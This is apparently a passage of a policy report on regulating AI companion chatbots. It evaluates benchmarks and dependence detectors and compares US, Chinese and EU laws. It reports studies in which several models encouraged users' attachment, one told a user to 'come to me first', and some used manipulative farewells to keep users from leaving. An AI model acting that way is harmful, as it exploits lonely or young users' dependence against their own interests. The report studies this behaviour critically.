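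Reminders do well on only one of the four questions, whether compliance is easy to check. A trial could randomly assign ordinary companion users to see no reminder, one at the start or one every hour, and test both the short and the fuller wording. It should measure attachment and distress, and include enough isolated people to detect harm to them even if the reminders have little effect on the average user.

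### Testing a companion before it does harm

If regulators wait for users to become dependent before acting, a feature may already have reached millions of people. They could instead use tools that researchers have developed to test how a companion behaves or to look for early signs of trouble in users' messages.

#### Scoring the AI's replies

INTIMA, a benchmark by Kaffee and colleagues, takes the first approach. *CoMPASS* describes it as 368 single messages that represent 31 kinds of companionship behaviour, such as a user expressing affection. Graders classify each reply as encouraging companionship, maintaining a boundary or being neutral. In tests of five models, replies that encouraged companionship were the most common.

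A single reply may not show how human-like a chatbot's behaviour is, because some behaviours can emerge later in the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 14 human-like behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn.

CoMPASS tests chatbots in conversations of up to 12 turns. Another AI plays one of four users, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widower who opens with small talk. Each conversation starts with an ordinary request. Depending on the condition, the simulated user then increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses growing attachment, relies on it more for decisions and company, or does all three. In a control condition, the user does none of these. Two other AIs score every reply on seven behaviours, such as returning affection or agreeing to replace human company, from 0 (maintains a boundary)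 to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour).

The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. When the user escalated in all three ways, six models encouraged the behaviour significantly more than in the control condition, and the two Claude models did not. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available.

The ranking of the models seems fairly reliable. One grader was itself a Claude model, which might raise suspicions about Claude's good result, but the other came from OpenAI and produced almost the same order. The scores are another matter:

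| | Claude grader | OpenAI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52% | 9% |
| Average in the control condition | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest-scoring model compared with the lowest | 7.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Significant increases when the user escalated in one way | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Suppose a law required an average score below 1. The average for ordinary conversations would easily pass with the first grader but fail with the second, even before the user had expressed any attachment. A regulator could therefore use CoMPASS to compare models but not yet to set a legal limit. The researchers consider human grading the necessary next step, as it would help determine which AI grader is more accurate.

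CoMPASS also tests general-purpose models rather than companion apps, includes no children among its characters, and mostly measures how the AI reacts to the user's advances. An app that starts the romance or sends pleading notifications could still score well. Because the prompts are public, a company could also train its model to pass, so regulators would need to keep some characters secret and change them regularly.

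#### Looking for signs in users' messages

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations that 110 adult users had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. Separately, they looked for 35 kinds of harm that had arisen through the relationship, including distress and loss of autonomy.

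An alarm that went off at every sign of overreliance would bother many people who were doing fine. At least one sign appeared in 72 conversations (63%), but harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five in six conversations with a sign showed no harm. Some signs are also very mild. The most common was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy.

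Repeated signs of overreliance may be more informative than isolated ones. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages with such a sign, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring combinations of signs rather than isolated messages. This is reasonable, but they report only which signs and harms occurred together, not whether the combinations came before harm. They also count "emotional dependence" as a sign of overreliance and "dependency" as a harm, so some of the association follows from the definitions.

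The researchers also tested whether AI could detect the signs automatically. At least one detector met their standard for 12 of the 14 signs. None caught the other two, returning compulsively and no longer needing to talk to other people, which are the closest to what dependence means. The data contained only one example of the first and five of the second, too few to test the detectors well.

The detectors would also do worse in practice than in the test, where examples of emotional dependence were more common. They made up one message in five in the test but only about one in 70 in the full conversations. The best score for this sign is consistent with a detector that catches 78% of those messages and is correct in 78% of its alarms in the test. If its false alarm rate stayed the same in ordinary use, only about one alarm in six would be correct. The true share may well be higher, because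 half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult.

Role-play is another gap. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 of the 155 donated conversations, more than a quarter, because they consisted of storytelling, in which "I can't live without you" may be a line of dialogue. Role-play is a main attraction of the apps these conversations came from. Detection also requires a company to analyse its users' most intimate conversations, which the researchers did only with consent and on their own computers.

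No study has shown that CoMPASS scores or these detectors predict who will come to harm. To test the detectors, researchers would have to flag users now and check on them several months later. A useful first check of CoMPASS could already be done by running it on Kirk and colleagues' five versions of one model, whose effects on attachment they measured in a randomised trial. This would show whether higher scores go with stronger attachment. If scores kept rising with warmth, the warmest version would rank as the riskiest, even though people became most attached to a milder one.

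## What current and proposed laws target

Lawmakers are regulating companion chatbots without a validated test of which ones cause dependence. Twelve US states had passed laws on them by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter laws for minors.

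| Instrument | Status | Who it protects | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | All users | Disclosure and suicide protocols |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Disclosure, suicide protocols, break reminders |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Reminders, freedom to leave, a ban on inducing dependence |
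| California's SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026, most duties start 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Feature limits, time limits, risk assessments, audits |
| New York's S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | A list of prohibited features |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Under-18s | A ban on designs likely to create dependence |

The European Union had no law specifically about AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament in May. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC, found existing EU law promising but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is meant to fill part of this gap, but the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

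The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a US Senate bill, begins with findings that teenagers are forming deep emotional bonds with chatbots. The bill will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

All twelve state laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act was due to impose a similar requirement from 2 August 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. Disclosure is therefore the most widespread rule, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce attachment.

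China has gone further and made disclosure a remedy for dependence. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a noticeable alert, such as a pop-up, stating that the content comes from an AI. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar in Beijing, defends such reminders for users who begin to confuse virtual bonds with real relationships, and they might well help those users. But Sahandi and Banks found deep companionship among people who didn't attribute a mind to the AI, and these people would learn nothing new from a pop-up. The provider also has to detect dependence first, which current detectors can't do reliably.

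Rules about what a companion may claim are better aimed. Washington's law requires providers to stop chatbots from expressly presenting themselves as human to any user. In California, operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion. A companion that follows these rules at least won't contradict its disclosure that it is an AI.

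The twelve laws also require protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocols address acute danger rather than dependence, so the case for them doesn't depend on attachment research. Their quality may vary. Oregon requires providers to draw on clinical best practice when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Tobey and colleagues found no reference to clinical practice in the other ten laws.

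### Protection that stops at 18

Ten of the twelve state laws give minors extra protection, and S9051B, SB 1119 and the KIDS Act all focus on minors. Under S9051B, for example, a companion may tell an adult New Yorker that it has missed them, but may not say this to anyone under 18. Yet the best evidence on design, from the British trial and the experiments on farewells, comes from adults.

Lawmakers can defend special rules for children on grounds other than evidence of greater risk. Children have less experience to judge a companion by, and states already restrict many things for them that adults may choose. Some children also start confiding in AI early. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The figure is rough because only some of the survey's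 970 respondents, who were aged 11 to 17, were that young.

In the same survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. This gap is a problem for any law that relies on parents to notice what their children are doing. SB 1119 avoids it by making the protective settings the default and keeping them locked if no parent has linked an account.

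The KIDS Act would set a minimum age for social media but not for companions. Children could open their own social media accounts at 15, and 13- and 14-year-olds could have only a limited account supervised by a parent (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Members of the European Parliament had asked for a minimum age of 16 for companions too, unless parents agree (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The research shows that the design of companions matters but supports no particular age, so the Commission's choice to regulate design is easier to defend than an age limit would be.

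### Features the laws restrict

New York's S9051B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that an operator may not provide to any user until an age check has shown that the user is an adult. SB 1119 (text published by CalMatters, 2026) requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour and adds default settings that only a parent can change. The table compares the features most relevant to attachment.

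| Feature | New York's S9051B | California's SB 1119 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of emotion | Prohibited | Reasonable measures | Part of a package that increased attachment |
| Memory | No use of personal details after 12 hours or from earlier sessions | Off by default | Little effect in a month |
| Flattery | Prohibited | Reasonable measures if excessive | Effect on attachment unclear |
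| Unprompted emotional questions | Prohibited | No specific rule | Emotional topics increased reliance |
| Romance | Prohibited as a personal relationship | Reasonable measures | Untested |
| Discouraging users from leaving | Emotional appeals prohibited | Reasonable measures | Delays leaving, effect on dependence untested |
| Notifications | No specific rule | Off by default | Untested |
| Long sessions | No specific rule | One hour at a time, two hours a day | Heavy use may be a symptom |

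The clearest mismatch between regulation and evidence is over memory, which New York, California and the Commission all want to restrict, although it made little difference to attachment in the British trial. The Commission's reasons are that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time, as summarised in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The first is a good reason. The second is plausible but has not been tested over the months or years that such reinforcement might take.

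Limiting what a chatbot can remember can also endanger children. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, New York's S9051B may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn her. The same could happen if a child disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. California and the KIDS Act make exceptions for safety, but S9051B does not.

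New York's list may also miss the most effective way to delay a goodbye, which is to appeal to curiosity. The law prohibits emotional appeals, such as begging a 15-year-old to stay, but no item on the list clearly covers a companion that says "before you go, I want to say one more thing." California's rule against discouraging breaks might cover it. China's rule fits the experiments best because providers may not obstruct users from leaving by continuing to engage them. It also protects adults.

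In other places, the New York list is too broad. It covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a human fictional character, so it appears to stop a general-purpose chatbot from playing Juliet for a 16-year-old's English homework. There is no trial evidence that this role-play would make the student attached to the chatbot.

The two states also differ in how they treat mistakes. In New York, a feature is unsafe if it produces a listed output "at any point" during an interaction. If a chatbot sent a million replies a day to minors in the state and flattered them in one out of 10,000, it would send 100 flattering replies a day. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day if a court counted each reply separately, which the law leaves open. In California, an operator that took reasonable measures could defend itself despite the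 occasional bad reply. The Californian standard is more realistic because language models are unpredictable, but it gives companies more room to argue that a frequent failure was reasonable.

Connecticut's test could be stricter than either. It bars providers from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar test, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Almost any language model is capable of a harmful reply if a user tries hard enough, so the test's strictness will depend largely on what courts consider foreseeable.

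S9051B does not address the distress that a sudden change can cause, and the law could itself cause some. It takes effect nine weeks after the governor signed it. A teenager's companion may then stop claiming to love him and stop remembering his troubles overnight, much as Replika's companions changed in February 2023. In China, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended customised characters, including virtual partners and recreations of dead people, around the time China's new rules took effect. Requiring companies to warn existing users and explain the change would have added little burden.

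### Dependence as an outcome

Another weakness of listing features is that a company can invent a tactic that isn't on the list. The KIDS Act would avoid this by regulating the result. Its Article 14 would require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. It would apply to general chatbots as well as companions.

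This approach also covers the combined effect of a companion's messages. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her that it missed her, promises always to be there and encourages her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. Even if no single message is harmful, months of them might teach her to rely on the companion instead of people.

The Act would also target the right outcome, because dependence does more harm than fondness and the two are only loosely related, at least among celebrity fans. But someone has to decide where fondness becomes dependence. Roeingh suggests that the grey area begins when the companion acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from people. An inspector could check for all of these, but they are behaviours of the product rather than symptoms in the child, so using them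 as the test would turn a rule about outcomes into another list of features.

China's rules similarly forbid services to "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction" (translation from TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*). *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules' definitions and proposes considering users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. This proposal has some support, because psychological distress predicted problematic fandom much better than the strength of the bond did. But providers would have to assess users' mental health, probably by analysing what they confide.

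The KIDS Act's more detailed list of addictive designs may not help much with regulating companions. The list includes notifications that pull minors back and rewards they lose if they don't return regularly, but Galissaire describes it as part of an article on social media and video-sharing platforms. To act against such a feature in a companion, a regulator might have to show that it was likely to create emotional dependence, which nobody has tested.

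### Could a provider show in advance that a design is safe?

The word "likely" is hard to apply because it could mean that any given child will probably become dependent, or that at least some children will. Suppose a companion has a million underage users and 0.15% of them become dependent on it. Each child's risk is very low, yet 1,500 children would be dependent. Nearly every companion would pass under the first reading, and every popular one would fail under the second. The Commission would have to set a threshold, and it would make most sense to compare the design with a plainer version of the same chatbot, since some children would become dependent on almost anything.

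Suppose a company wants to give teenagers a companion with a new, warmer personality. It could start with an audit in which simulated teenagers confide in the companion, flirt with it and try to leave. The audit would show whether the companion used known pressure tactics, but not whether teenagers would become dependent on it.

The next step would be a randomised trial. Half the participants would get the warm version and half the plain one, and they would have to be free to use it as much or as little as they liked. After several months, researchers would ask about failed attempts to cut down, contact with friends and whether participants kept returning although they enjoyed it less. To show that the warm version is not much worse, the company would need roughly this many people in each group:

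people per group = 12.4 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *margin*²

Here *p* is the share of people who show signs of dependence with the plain version, and the margin is the largest increase the regulator would accept. The factor of 12.4 is set so that a company whose design is truly no worse has an 80% chance of proving it with 95% confidence. If *p* is 21% and the margin is two percentage points, each group needs about 5,100 people. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple that number. In total, 1,820 people finished the month-long British trial.

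Few companies could recruit more than 10,000 teenagers for such a trial, and an ethics board might object to giving them a product to see whether they become dependent on it. Testing adults first would be easier, but results from 30-year-olds may not hold for 13-year-olds. The company might also replace the underlying model before the trial ended.

So the company can't strictly show in advance that the design is safe. It could reasonably show that the companion uses no known pressure tactics and that, over a few months, adults and older teenagers did no worse with it than with a plain version. It could then release the companion gradually, leave a random group of users on the plain version and compare the two groups for a year or more. The KIDS Act would make this possible by requiring providers to assess risks before deployment and monitor them afterwards. But it would exempt micro and small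 enterprises from the monitoring, even though a company with few employees can have many users.

SB 1119 is more modest. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must document how it evaluated certain harms to children, cite the benchmarks it used and, if it used only public ones, justify that choice. It must also submit to independent audits. Operators can comply with these duties, but the list of harms they must evaluate includes severe psychological harm without naming dependence. An operator could therefore complete the assessment without measuring dependence.

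### Objections and replies

Restrictions could take support away from people who have little of it, though most of the rules wouldn't. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, told Beijing Review that her children "can't always be by my side" and that her AI speaker puts her at ease. Losing that support would be a real loss, because a caring chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness. But a companion can let Chen leave when she wants and still be kind to her, and once a provider has checked users' ages, the new American laws protect only minors.

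The objection is more serious for a 15-year-old who is gay and can't tell his parents. In New York, his chatbot will no longer be able to ask, unprompted, how he is feeling or draw on what he said about it last week. He may have nobody else to tell, and the case for the memory limit is too weak to justify ignoring his situation. Adding a safety exception and letting him choose what the chatbot remembers would address much of the objection.

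Adults may also resent a regulator deciding what sort of relationship they can have. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) finds that the early New York and California laws left that choice to users and intervened only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft rules regulated the relationship itself. S9051B and SB 1119 have since brought the American approach to minors closer to the Chinese one.

How much weight user autonomy deserves depends on the feature. Manipulative farewell messages target users who have already decided to leave, so banning these messages protects that decision. But many adults want warmth from a companion, and its modest effect on separation distress hardly justifies overruling them. A company could make its companion less relationship-seeking by default and let adults change the setting.

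Privacy is a harder problem, because a provider can't find out which users are children without checking everyone. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version of the New York bill partly for this reason. The final law generally requires operators to delete information collected for an age check immediately afterward. Operators must also offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, unless the attorney general's rules provide otherwise.

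*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California will rely mostly on an age bracket passed on by the phone's operating system or app store to determine users' ages. For users who come through a web browser, the proposed regulations would allow operators to estimate age from a face or check an identity document. An operator can avoid age checks by giving everyone the children's protections, but then adults would also face a two-hour daily limit.

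These safeguards reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she can stay anonymous may stop if she has to scan her face. Rules that take almost nothing away from adults, such as a ban on chatbots using manipulative farewells or inventing childhood memories, could apply to all users without an age check.

Industry groups mainly object that vague definitions cover ordinary assistants. S9051B covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, and exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may restrict tutoring and coding tools, and that the vague wording raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. The Business Council adds that students whose families can't afford a private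 tutor would lose the most.

The wide reach is justified because most people who seek company from AI use general-purpose chatbots. Tech Policy Press points out that an age check limited to features designed for sexual content could leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though people use them as companions.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child confides in a chatbot and it praises her for speaking up. A court might see that reply as harmless support or as the kind of flattery the law bans. New York's attorney general can issue rules that settle some of these cases, and Colorado's attorney general has already proposed rules for that state's law. Lawmakers could also keep the broad definition of a chatbot but prohibit only behaviour that an operator can easily check for, such as claiming to have had a childhood.

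Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, answered the industry's opposition by pointing to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. The case is a strong argument for the provisions on self-harm and secrecy, but a much weaker one for a ban on personal opinions or a 12-hour limit on remembering facts such as an allergy.
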